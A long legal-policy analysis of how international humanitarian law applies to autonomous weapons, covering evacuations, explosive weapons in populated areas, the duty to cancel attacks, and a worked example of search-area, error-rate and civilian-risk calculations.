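Many civilians can remain in an area after an evacuation, as happened in Gaza. On 13 October 2023, the Israeli military told everyone in the north, about 1.1 million people, to move south, and the United Nations understood that they had 24 hours. Most left over the following weeks, but early in 2024 the United Nations estimated that some 300,000 people, more than a quarter of the original number, were still in the north. Some could not be moved from hospitals. Others feared the journey or reasonably doubted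 that the south was safer, since Israel was bombing it too.

That October, Israeli forces dropped leaflets warning that anyone who stayed might be considered an accomplice of a terrorist organisation. The military then told reporters that it did not intend to treat people as members of the armed group merely because they had not left. The later statement is the legally correct one, because staying at home is not taking a direct part in hostilities.

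This is a serious problem for a weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile. If the commander warns the valley's 400 residents and a quarter of them stay, 100 people are still there. If she then treats the valley as empty and gives the munition a looser profile or a longer operating time, her warning may have made them less safe. The warning helped the 300 who left, but she still has to find out who stayed. The evacuation also puts large numbers of civilians on the roads, in the same kinds of vans and lorries that armies use.

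### Casualties in towns

The case for keeping autonomous weapons out of towns rests partly on the harm other weapons have done there. Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, counted 49,814 people killed or injured by explosive weapons in 7,792 incidents in 2025, according to figures reposted by Little Bunker (2026). Of those people, 45,362 (91%) were civilians, 44,135 of them in populated areas.

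The charity collects its figures from English-language media, so it misses incidents that those outlets don't report. This method probably also overstates the civilian share, because journalists are more likely to report a bombed market than a shelled trench, and armies tend to hide their losses. The number of civilians is therefore best read as a minimum, and the 91% as a rough guide.

The Explosive Weapons Monitor, a project of a network of campaign groups, uses a different method. It counted at least 22,616 civilian deaths from explosive weapons in 65 countries and territories in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Israel to Blame for 56% of 22,600+ Civilians Killed by Explosive Weapons* (2026). This figure includes deaths from attacks outside towns. The project takes deaths from ACLED, a database of political violence, and adds deaths of aid workers, teachers and health workers from another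 organisation, Insecurity Insight. It says it estimates a range for injuries from the number of deaths, rather than counting injuries directly.

The total was 21% lower than in 2024, when the project recorded about 28,600 deaths. Humanity & Inclusion's *Explosive Weapons Killed More Than 22,600 Civilians in 2025, New Report Finds* (2026) attributes almost all of the fall to ceasefires in Gaza and Lebanon and says the toll rose elsewhere.

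Neither count separates autonomous weapons from others, and people presumably aimed the weapons that did nearly all the harm. The figures show what explosions do among crowded buildings, whoever chooses the target, but not that places outside towns are safe. The charity counted only 1,227 civilian casualties outside populated areas, but that total depends on how many attacks there were as well as how dangerous each one was.

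### The 2022 declaration

States responded to this pattern with a political declaration on protecting civilians from explosive weapons in populated areas. After almost three years of consultations led by Ireland, they settled the text in June 2022 and formally adopted it in Dublin on 18 November. Endorsing states commit to ensuring that their armed forces adopt policies to avoid civilian harm (ICRC 2026). These policies include "restricting or refraining as appropriate from the use of explosive weapons in populated areas" when that use may be expected to harm civilians or civilian objects.

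The phrase "as appropriate" lets each state decide when to restrict such attacks and when to refrain from them. The declaration is also not a treaty. INEW, the campaign network behind the Monitor, calls it an "international political commitment" in *Political Declaration on the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2024). A state that breaks it may face criticism but has not violated the law unless it has also broken IHL.

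The number of states endorsing the declaration has grown slowly, from 83 in November 2022 to about 90 now. In July 2026 the ICRC gave totals of 91 in its statement of position and 92 in questions and answers reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Frequently asked questions* (2026). The United States, Britain and France were among the first to endorse the declaration, according to Ní Aodha's *Major declaration on use of explosives in built-up areas adopted in Dublin*.

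Governments met in San José, Costa Rica, from 18 to 20 November 2025 to review progress on the declaration. They also aimed to advance its implementation and widen support for it, according to UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations institute for disarmament research. Honduras and Thailand had joined by then, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, and Mozambique announced that it would. In a paper written for the conference, the Explosive Weapons Monitor (2025) argues that the declaration's effect depends on whether states turn their pledges into national policies and procedures.

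That remains in doubt. The project's report on 2025 names eight endorsing states, including the United States, Turkey and Nigeria, whose forces reportedly harmed civilians with explosive weapons that year. Such reports do not prove that the eight broke the declaration, because it does not promise that no civilian will be harmed, but they do show how much its wording can allow.

The declaration does not mention autonomous weapons, but it applies to them whenever they carry explosives. A loitering munition that strikes a radar beside a block of flats is an explosive weapon in a populated area, whether a person or software picked the radar. The declaration's test is whether harm to civilians may be expected. A commander using a loitering munition will find this harder to judge than a gunner would, because she has to consider every place in the search area where the munition might strike, not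 just one address. If the area includes a town, she will usually have to conclude that harm may be expected.

The declaration does not forbid autonomous weapons in towns, and it does not cover those that fire ordinary bullets. The endorsing states also did not agree that attacks outside towns need no further limits. The declaration is a useful precedent for a limit based on place but a weak one for a binding rule, since many states probably endorsed it because it was not binding.

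### The incendiary weapons protocol

Protocol III to the CCW, a binding precedent from 1980, restricts incendiary weapons, which it defines as weapons designed primarily to set fire to objects or burn people. Article 2 prohibits attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on any military objective located within a "concentration of civilians". It allows attacks on such an objective with other incendiary weapons, such as those delivered by artillery, if the objective is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions to confine the fire to it.

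The protocol defines a concentration of civilians by the people in it, whether the concentration is permanent or temporary. Its examples include inhabited parts of cities, towns and villages, camps or columns of refugees or evacuees, and groups of nomads. The definition is clearer than "populated areas", which most readers would take to mean places on a map. The families leaving the valley by road count, and so would a camp of herders in the desert.

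To work for autonomous weapons, this rule would have to be changed to keep every concentration of civilians out of the search area. The protocol was written for an attacker who knows where the objective is and can see whether it lies among civilians, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon does not know where her munition will strike. The protocol also gives no minimum number of people for a concentration. A village clearly counts as one and a lone farmhouse presumably does not, so only the ordinary law of proportionality would protect a family in the farmhouse.

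Protocol III also shows how states can narrow such a rule. Its definition excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as smoke and illumination rounds. As a result, shells containing white phosphorus, which burns people severely, often fall outside the definition when armies describe them as smoke shells. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by what their designers intended would invite the same argument. The ICRC's definition avoids this argument because it depends on what the weapon does after activation.

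When the United States joined the protocol in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons among civilians where it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. The usual example is a store of chemical or biological agents, which a fire might destroy but an explosion might scatter. A similar argument exists for autonomous weapons, since a small munition that recognises a rocket launcher in a street might kill fewer people than an artillery barrage on the whole block.

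This is a fair objection to an absolute ban on autonomous weapons in towns, but it assumes that the barrage is the only alternative. If an operator can guide the same small munition by radio, the explosion is still smaller than the barrage and a person checks the street first. The objection applies only where jamming prevents radio control. Even there, the commander would need good evidence that the software can find the launcher among delivery vans, and that evidence is hardest to get in towns.

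Defensive weapons raise a stronger objection. Active protection systems on tanks fire at incoming rockets within a fraction of a second, and crews need them most in towns, where an enemy can shoot from any window. Under the ICRC's wording, a crew would have to switch the system off on entering an inhabited street. Few armies would accept that, and civilians might not be any safer, because the rocket would explode against the tank instead.

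Exempting systems that only engage munitions in flight seems justified here, though proportionality still applies. A tank's interceptor can kill someone on the pavement, so a commander should count that danger when deciding whether to send the tank down a street. Larger systems that protect a whole town need more caution. What they shoot down falls on the town, and if its airport is still open, their operators could mistake an airliner for a missile, as the unit outside Tehran did.

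## Dealing with civilians who enter after activation

Civilians may enter a valley that was empty when the commander activated her munition. A farmer may come back for his animals, or a bus may take the valley road because shells are falling on the main one. The munition keeps searching for targets after they enter. Whether the commander must react, and whether she can, depends on what her side can find out in time.

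### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The customary rule, as the ICRC records it, is slightly weaker because it requires only that each side do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

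Article 57(2)(a) is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 57(2)(b) does not specify whom it addresses. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol explains that Article 57(2)(b) applies above all to the people carrying out the attack, such as a pilot who finds a market where she expected a depot. The drafters could assume that someone would be close enough to notice, but nobody is in that position once an autonomous weapon is active.

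The munition's software might detect the bus, but that alone does not fulfil anyone's duty, because IHL binds people. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the CCW expert group, also accepts this. It adds that a command carries out its duties through many people, and that no single soldier has to perform all of them. So if scouts on a ridge see the bus and can reach someone able to stop the munition, the danger has become apparent to the commander's side.

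An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that it may cause excessive civilian harm. On a literal reading, this duty never arises if nobody is looking, which would reward a commander for not looking. The ICRC rejects this result and holds that attackers must gather and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I supports this view because it requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations.

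### The railway bridge at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica in southern Serbia. The crew steered the bomb using pictures from a camera in its nose. A passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight, and the bomb hit the train. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found that at least ten people had died, though other estimates are higher.

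General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the train had appeared with less than a second to go. The video NATO had shown later turned out to run at about three times real speed. The committee thought that even on a critic's analysis of the footage, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. It recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb.

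The crew had chosen the target and the time, and one of them was watching a live picture and had a working link to the bomb. But someone concentrating on an aiming point may not notice what is coming from the side, and near the end of the flight it is too late to steer the bomb away. The second bomb is harder to excuse, because by then the crew had reason to know that a train was there.

An autonomous weapon would make two of these problems worse. The first is that a longer attack gives a train more time to arrive. If trains crossed at random about once an hour, the chance of one arriving would be about 1 in 60 during a bomb's one-minute flight, and about 2 in 5 while a munition searched the same stretch of line for 30 minutes. The second is that nobody may learn what the first strike hit, and another munition with the same target profile could then attack the same place without anyone having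 decided to continue.

Software that could recognise a train might respond better than a human operator, because it would not be distracted by an aiming point and could react in a fraction of a second. It would still need a sensor pointed at the railway and enough time to turn the munition away.

### When the attack takes place

The duty to cancel applies to an attack, so it matters whether an attack is already under way while the munition searches. The ICRC, which dates the attack from activation, finds support in the 1996 mines protocol, where the rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac explain that the protocol repeats much of the ban on indiscriminate attacks but refers to indiscriminate "use", which it defines as certain kinds of placement. Activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to placing a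 mine. They allow a possible exception for a weapon activated elsewhere that starts searching only when it reaches its search area.

On this view, the commander must consider the possibility of a bus before she activates the munition, if she could reasonably foresee one. If she learns of the bus ten minutes after activation and can still cancel the attack, she must do so.

The United States, by contrast, stated in its 2019 paper that the rules address attacks, and that merely activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all". It compared some autonomous weapons to anti-tank mines, which soldiers may lawfully lay without intending to destroy a particular tank. The United States (2020) again listed, as one use of autonomy, engaging targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

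If the attack began only when the munition selected a target, no attack would be under way while the bus drove up the valley, so there would be nothing to cancel. Once the munition selected a target, the attack would be over in seconds, with no person taking part. Applied strictly, this reading would give Article 57(2)(b) almost no effect.

The United States does not go that far. The same paper expects a commander to assess the risk to civilians from activating the weapon, and to consider warnings, monitoring and self-destruction as precautions. This removes much of the practical difference between the two views, but they still differ on whether the commander must keep checking. Monitoring is a way to perform a duty that already applies if the attack starts at activation, but only one precaution among others if it starts later. Even then, the requirement of constant care would oblige her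 to react to a bus she knew about.

In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, an international law research centre in The Hague, proposes grouping engagements into attacks by how close together they are in time and space. He argues that treating each shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, while treating each activation as one attack would permit very extensive autonomous activity.

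The Asser Institute (2024) gives the example of a commander who activates a weapon at noon against a platoon of tanks. The weapon fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander sends it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. That makes 13 attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's method gives five, presumably because the platoon was in one place and the other four tanks were in separate places.

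How strikes are grouped affects how often the duty to verify or cancel recurs. Under Kwik's approach, the commander would have to consider newcomers again when the weapon moved to another place or enough time had passed. The approach usefully links each new check to what may have changed, but it is harder to apply over the valley because the commander does not know in advance where the strikes will fall or how they will cluster.

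States also disagree about whether someone must supervise the weapon after activation. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, some argue that the duty of constant care requires supervision, while others reply that the law requires only feasible precautions. The chair of the CCW expert group noted in 2020 that human judgement had to be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid, but did not specify how close.

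States disagree partly about whether a machine could notice civilians who enter after activation. Australia, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States think the limits on automating such assessments depend mainly on what the technology can do in the circumstances. Switzerland, Venezuela (writing for the Non-Aligned Movement) and a group of states that includes Austria, Brazil and Germany think the assessments need human judgement. Johansen (2018), in *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, says that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle and that the open question is where.

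The ICRC's answer is better for the people on the bus, because the danger to them begins when they enter an area where a munition is searching. But it protects them only if the commander has estimated how likely civilians are to enter, or can respond when they do.

### How likely someone is to enter

Suppose people enter at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour, the search area is *A* square kilometres and the operating time is *T* hours. On average, *rAT* people will enter. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the time can be divided into very short slices, each with a tiny chance of an arrival. Multiplying together the chances that each slice passes without one gives e^(−*rAT*), so

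chance that at least one person enters = 1 − e^(−*rAT*)

With an invented rate of 0.1, or one person per 10 km² per hour, the results are as follows.

| Search area | Operating time | Average number of entries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 2 | 86% |
| 10 km² | 30 minutes | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2 km² | 2 hours | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2 km² | 30 minutes | 0.1 | 10% |

Even if a 10 km² area gets only one visitor an hour, someone will probably enter it during a two-hour search of the whole area. To bring the chance of this below 5%, the commander would have to limit the munition to about 15 minutes over 2 km².

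The formula assumes that arrivals are proportional to area, which suits people who come out of cellars inside the area. People passing through must cross its perimeter, which shrinks more slowly than the area. A circle of 10 km² has a perimeter of 11.2 km, and a circle of 2 km² has one of 5 km. If everyone came from outside, the chance for the small area and short time would be about 20%, twice the figure in the table.

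The commander also has to estimate *r*, and a video showing no arrivals is weaker evidence of a low rate than it may seem. If *r* were 0.1, a drone watching the whole 10 km² for three hours would still see nobody arrive about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance of an entry during the operation is below 10%, she would need to watch the same area for about 28 times the planned operating time without seeing an arrival. For a 30-minute search, that is 14 hours, and the rate may change over that time, for example between night and day.

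A civilian who enters the area after activation will not necessarily be harmed. If a warhead kills within 50 metres and one person is at a random point in a 2 km² area, a single strike has about a 0.4% chance of killing that person. The real danger is greater, because civilians and military vehicles use the same roads and a civilian's car may match the target profile.

The assumption of independent arrivals fails when people travel together. Suppose the average is still 0.1 people per square kilometre per hour, but they come in groups of 50. The chance that anyone enters 10 km² in two hours falls from 86% to about 4%, but any entry puts 50 people in danger at once. Refugees often travel in groups. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircrews attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo that they had taken for a military column. They killed some 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees travelling by tractor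 and trailer.

Fighting can also suddenly raise the rate at which civilians enter. If shelling starts in the next town, hundreds of people may take the valley road within an hour, making a count from the quiet days before useless. The commander's own strikes can have a similar effect, since an explosion brings relatives, ambulances and people looking for the wounded to the place where the munitions are finding targets.

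### Keeping people out

The 1996 mines protocol offers a model for keeping civilians out. Soldiers who hand-lay anti-personnel mines without the required self-destruction and self-deactivation features must put them inside a marked perimeter. Military personnel must monitor the area, and fencing or other means must effectively keep civilians out. The marking must be durable and visible to someone about to enter. Before abandoning the area, the soldiers must clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept responsibility for it.

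The protocol relaxes the rule for mines that throw their fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may use these without a fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays in the immediate vicinity and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out.

This model could suit a gun that guards a fixed strip of ground, but it suits the valley badly. Enclosing 10 km² would take at least 11 km of fence, on land that the enemy may hold, and the fence would show the enemy which area to avoid. People cut fences to sell the wire or to get home, and small children cannot read warning signs. The protocol also excuses soldiers from the rule when enemy action forces them out of the area. This exception is understandable, but it leaves the area unguarded just when civilians may be moving through.

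The United States argues that an autonomous weapon might be more discriminate than a marked and monitored minefield, or than artillery fire meant to block a route, so using one could itself be a precaution. This is plausible for a weapon that reacts only to tanks. But such a weapon can still kill a pedestrian standing near the tank, so people need to be kept away even if the weapon is better at recognizing targets.

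### Stopping the weapon

When the commander cannot keep civilians out, she can have someone who is able to recall the munition watch the area. A self-destruction timer is no substitute, because a timer set for 30 minutes does not protect a family that arrives after ten minutes.

The watcher has to look beyond the search area. Suppose it takes two minutes to notice a vehicle, report it, decide and send the recall. A bus travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in that time, so she must spot it at least that far outside the boundary. For a circular search area of 2 km², this means watching about 14 km². For people on foot, a belt of about 170 metres around the search area would be enough.

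Recall fails if the enemy jams the link, if the watcher has too many munitions to follow, or if the munition is in the last seconds of its dive, as at Grdelica. The watcher also needs somewhere to send the munition. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, includes a missile that the attacker redirects in flight after learning something new about its target. *Scenario 27* considers whether redirecting a missile is itself an attack. If it is, the commander must also assess where she sends the munition.

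Another option is software that breaks off the attack when it detects people. It needs no communications link and can react faster than a person. But a radar has a crew, so a munition that broke off whenever it detected people would hardly ever strike. To ignore the crew, it would have to distinguish them from civilians, the kind of judgement that is hardest to automate. It might instead break off if it counted more people than a crew normally has. It would still fail to detect passengers inside a bus and people indoors, and an enemy could prevent the strike by placing a few dummies or civilians beside the radar. A munition that only receives radio signals could not detect people.

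The ICRC holds that technical features of this kind do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also point out that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, whereas resuming a suspended one may not. But if the munition broke off because someone had arrived, the commander's earlier assessment no longer describes the area. The safer rule would bar the munition from resuming its attack until the commander has reassessed the area.

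Shortening the operating time requires neither a communications link nor a good sensor, but it does not let the weapon respond to civilians who arrive while it is active. A convoy may arrive in the first minute. Splitting two hours into eight periods of 15 minutes leaves the total exposure the same unless the commander checks the area before each period and is willing to stop.

The formula gives a rough comparison of these measures. The table uses a search area of 10 km² and again an entry rate of 0.1. It also assumes, using invented percentages, that the fence turns back 90% of people and that the watcher notices 90% of entries in time to stop the munition.

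| Measure | Operating time | Chance that someone enters and the munition keeps searching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 86% |
| Shorter time only | 30 minutes | 39% |
| Fence only | 2 hours | 18% |
| Watcher only | 2 hours | 18% |
| Watcher and shorter time | 30 minutes | 5% |
| Fence and watcher | 2 hours | 2% |

The last two rows hold only if the watcher's success rate stays constant. Fog may hide people from her and from the munition's camera, and a jammer may cut the link she needs to intervene. Her commander should therefore decide before activation how long the munition may continue once nobody can recall it. If the commander accepts a 5% chance that someone enters unnoticed during that period, the munition can keep searching the 10 km² for only about three minutes.

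## Assessing all the limits together: a worked case

A commander who has chosen a target type, a search area, an operating time, a cap on engagements and a setting still has to judge them together, because how much a weakness in one limit matters depends on the others. An invented case with simple numbers illustrates this.

The commander has moved from the valley to a farming district, where an enemy armoured unit has scattered its vehicles. She proposes to send an uncrewed aircraft that carries twelve small missiles and, once activated, finds and attacks the vehicles by itself. A legal reviewer must advise her, and he begins by listing the assumptions behind her plan.

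| Limit or fact | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Target type | Tanks and tracked troop carriers |
| Enemy vehicles of that type in the district | 5, and the software accepts 90% of those it sees |
| Search area | 50 km² |
| Operating time | 40 minutes, enough to look at everything in the area once |
| Civilian look-alikes | 0.4 per km² |
| Look-alikes that the software wrongly accepts | 1% |
| Cap | 6 engagements |
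| Setting | Farmland with 60 inhabited houses, no evacuation |

Look-alikes are civilian objects, such as combine harvesters and excavators, that resemble an armoured vehicle closely enough for the software to misidentify them. The numbers are made up, and only the relations between them apply to real attacks.

The target type is the easiest item to approve, because tanks and tracked troop carriers are military by nature. It also determines what counts as a look-alike. If the commander added the lorries that the enemy has requisitioned, every civilian lorry of the same models would become a look-alike, and the software could hardly tell them apart. With 15 enemy lorries and 100 civilian ones in the district, nearly nine in ten of the strikes on lorries would hit civilian ones.

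The setting is the hardest item. Using the rate invented for the valley, the entry formula gives a 96% chance that someone would enter the 50 km² area within 40 minutes, even if the residents stayed indoors. If states had adopted the ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, the reviewer would reject the plan here. Existing law contains no such rule, so he has to continue the assessment.

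### The expected number of wrong engagements

On average the aircraft will pass over 20 look-alikes, and it has a 1% chance of accepting each. So

wrong engagements = area × look-alikes per km² × share wrongly accepted = 50 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.2

The chance of at least one wrong engagement is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, while the commander can expect to hit an average of 4.5 of the five enemy vehicles.

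IHL sets no permitted error rate, and lawyers may disagree about which duty covers the 0.2. One could argue that because a harvester is not a lawful target, attacking one by mistake falls only under the duties to verify targets and take precautions, not under proportionality. But a commander who can foresee such mistakes must account for them somewhere, and it seems artificial to leave them out when she weighs the expected harm against the advantage.

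The figure also leaves out the people near the correct targets. If one enemy vehicle in ten stands beside an inhabited house, and a strike there kills or injures two residents on average, the 4.5 correct strikes would cause 0.9 civilian casualties. If a wrongly struck harvester or lorry carries 1.5 people on average, the mistakes would add 0.3. A reviewer who looked only at the recognition software would miss three quarters of these casualties.

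The commander could avoid most of the expected casualties by forbidding strikes within 150 metres of any house. She would lose perhaps one strike in ten, because the 60 excluded circles cover about 4 km², less than a tenth of the area. The circles also cover some of the farm machinery, which tends to stand in yards.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table leaves out the cap and the circles around houses, and changes the other assumptions. Enemy vehicles and look-alikes are assumed to be spread evenly over the district.

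| Change | Right engagements | Wrong engagements | Chance of at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Area halved to 25 km² | 2.3 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Ten times as many look-alikes | 4.5 | 2 | 87% |
| Software wrongly accepts 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Software wrongly accepts 2%, area halved | 2.3 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Two hours, so three looks at each object | 5.0 | 0.6 | 45% |

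Halving the area halves both the wrong and the right engagements, so about four of every hundred strikes are wrong in either case. A smaller area exposes fewer civilian objects to the software, but the software is just as likely to mistake any one of them for a target. Only better software, or a place with fewer look-alikes for each tank (the base-rate problem again), lowers the proportion of wrong strikes.

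Where the area lies can therefore matter more than its size. Scouts might report that four of the five vehicles are in the woods covering the northern half of the district, which hold only 0.1 look-alikes per km². The aircraft would make 3.6 right engagements and 0.025 wrong ones in the north, and 0.9 right and 0.175 wrong among the fields in the southern half. The software's error rate is the same in both halves, but the commander would risk about one mistake for every five successes in the south and one for every 144 in the north.

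Tightening one limit can offset a looser one, because the formula multiplies its terms. If mud doubled the software's rate of wrong acceptance, the commander could get back to 0.2 by halving the area, as the fifth row shows. But she would then accept the same danger to civilians for half the military gain, which makes the attack harder to justify. In the extreme case of a one-square-kilometre wood that scouts are watching and that contains no look-alikes, even poor software would make no wrong engagements. But someone who knows the wood that well probably knows where the tanks are and could aim at them herself.

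Some weaknesses hardly affect the average. If the aircraft had fuel for four hours and its timer failed, it would look at everything six times and could make up to 1.2 wrong engagements. But if the timer fails once in 100 flights, this adds only 0.01 to the expected number, whereas underestimating the number of look-alikes tenfold adds 1.8. The reviewer should therefore spend more time on the count of harvesters than on the timer, although an engineer would find the timer easier to discuss.

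### How wrong the density could be

The commander's estimate of 0.4 look-alikes per km² might come from a drone that photographed 5 km² of the district and found two. A count that small is consistent with a true density anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.4 per km². The software's 1% error rate might come from a test in which it wrongly accepted three of 300 objects, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2.9%. If both figures were at the upper end, which is unlikely, the aircraft would make 2.1 wrong engagements on average instead of 0.2.

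If the true density were 4 per km², the drone would have found about 20 look-alikes in its 5 km² sample, so bad luck alone could not produce a tenfold error. Such an error would more likely come from counting at the wrong time. The photographs might date from March and the attack from August, when farmers have brought their machines out of the sheds and contractors have brought in more. The commander would have no excuse, because she could have foreseen a harvest.

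A plan with some margin for error remains acceptable despite this kind of mistake. In the northern woods, a tenfold error raises the expected number of wrong engagements only from 0.025 to 0.25, against 3.6 right ones. Over the whole district, it raises the number to 2. The reviewer has good reason to ask for new photographs on the morning of the attack and to recommend the northern half, even though the commander would have to leave one tank alone.

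### Failures that defeat several limits

The calculation assumes that the software has a separate 1% chance of accepting each look-alike. This can be badly wrong if several munitions share an error, or if one aircraft carrying many missiles repeats it. If low sun made the software accept every harvester it saw, the aircraft would accept about 20 look-alikes and 4.5 tanks. It would fire all twelve missiles and hit about ten civilian objects. The cap of six would reduce that to about five, and a pause for an officer's check after two engagements would reduce it to one or two.

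The cap is in the plan to limit the number of attacks if the recognition fails. It has almost no effect on an ordinary flight, because the aircraft will rarely find more than six things to attack.

A misplaced search area does more damage than faulty software. Somebody might enter the corners in the wrong coordinate system, or mistype a digit, and move the box several kilometres onto a market town. The box would still measure 50 km² and the timer would still work, but the circles would protect empty fields, the count of look-alikes would be for another place, and the residents would have had no warning. With 5 look-alikes per km², the aircraft would make about 2.5 wrong engagements and no right ones, with many people near each strike.

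| Failure | Limits it defeats | Limits that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong map | Search area, circles around houses, choice of setting | Target profile, operating time, cap |
| False satellite signal | Search area, circles around houses | Target profile, operating time, cap |
| Fault in the recognition software | Target type and profile | Search area, operating time, cap |
| Jammed radio link | Supervision, recall, pause for an officer's check if the aircraft continues without an answer | Limits stored on board |
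| Fault in a computer that runs every check | Possibly every programmed limit | Fuel, number of missiles |

The reviewer should ask what each limit depends on, because limits that depend on the same map protect civilians against a wrong map no better than one limit would. If the area check, the circles and a supervisor each failed independently once in 100 flights, all three would fail together once in a million flights. But if one flight in 500 carries the wrong map, and the supervisor is looking at the same map, the chance of all three failing together is at least one in 500.

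### Reviewing the weapon and reviewing the attack

The figure of 0.2 combines estimates that different officials make at different times. The people who test the weapon can estimate the 1%, perhaps years before a war, but only someone planning this attack can estimate the 0.4.

Article 36 of Protocol I applies at an earlier stage, when a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The party must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's 1987 commentary bases this determination on the weapon's normal, expected use, since nobody could foresee every misuse. That leaves out little for a rifle or a bomb, but for the aircraft it leaves out the density of look-alikes, so a review that simply declared the weapon lawful would give the commander almost no information about her district.

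A weapons review can still help by attaching conditions. The reviewers might approve the aircraft only against armoured vehicles, only with a tested software version, and only where a recent count shows fewer than a stated number of look-alikes. The commander's legal adviser then checks whether the district meets these conditions and adds any others this attack requires. Article 82 of the Protocol already requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. But Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so other governments can't see whether a review set any conditions.

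The United States is not a party to Protocol I, but it has its own procedure in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

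The farming case meets this requirement if the aircraft reliably stops after 40 minutes and stays inside its 50 km². A plan for nine hours over 5,000 km² would also meet it, provided the commander intended it. The directive requires the weapon to keep to the commander's limits but lets her choose them. It also allows the weapon to obtain operator input instead of stopping, but a jammed aircraft that cannot reach its operator has to stop.

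The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces field them. Before development, the officials must verify that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", which in the farming district include the harvesters. A supervised weapon that defends a ship or base against a sudden or massed missile attack needs no such approval, but the commander's aircraft would. Approval lapses if the software, targets, environment or enemy's likely countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. An aircraft approved for the desert might therefore need a new approval for farmland, although "substantially" is open to interpretation. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

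The directive gives no acceptable number of wrong engagements either. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. It makes some sense to tie the acceptable level to the mission, since a figure of 0.2 might be acceptable for five tanks about to break through a front line but not for five tanks under repair.

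The directive may change soon or may have changed already. The Congressional Research Service lists January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department has since issued it. Any change must go to Congress's defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains.

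The memorandum does not mention limits on time or area. It calls for faster adoption of AI, and also for AI that is reliable and controllable, so a new text could keep, loosen or strengthen the clause on time and area. That month Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking what would reduce them if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. Compressed testing would matter directly in the farming district. To be 95% confident that the software wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of look-alikes, testers have to show it about 300 of them without a single error, and they would need a new set for each kind of countryside.

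### Practising with scenarios

UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides fictional scenarios for practising such judgements. They describe uses of lethal autonomous weapon systems on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in wars that involve armed groups, and draw on consultations with military, legal and technical experts. Governments can use the scenarios to test their rules of engagement, train legal advisers or support national weapons reviews.

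UNIDIR had planned the book under the title *Field Manual* (2026), with questions on IHL for each scenario. The new title fits better, because a manual would normally give answers. The compendium deliberately offers no legal conclusions, so a state cannot learn from it whether the farming attack is lawful. Persi Paoli and colleagues give part of the reason in an earlier UNIDIR study, which found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons are old disagreements about IHL that autonomy makes larger.

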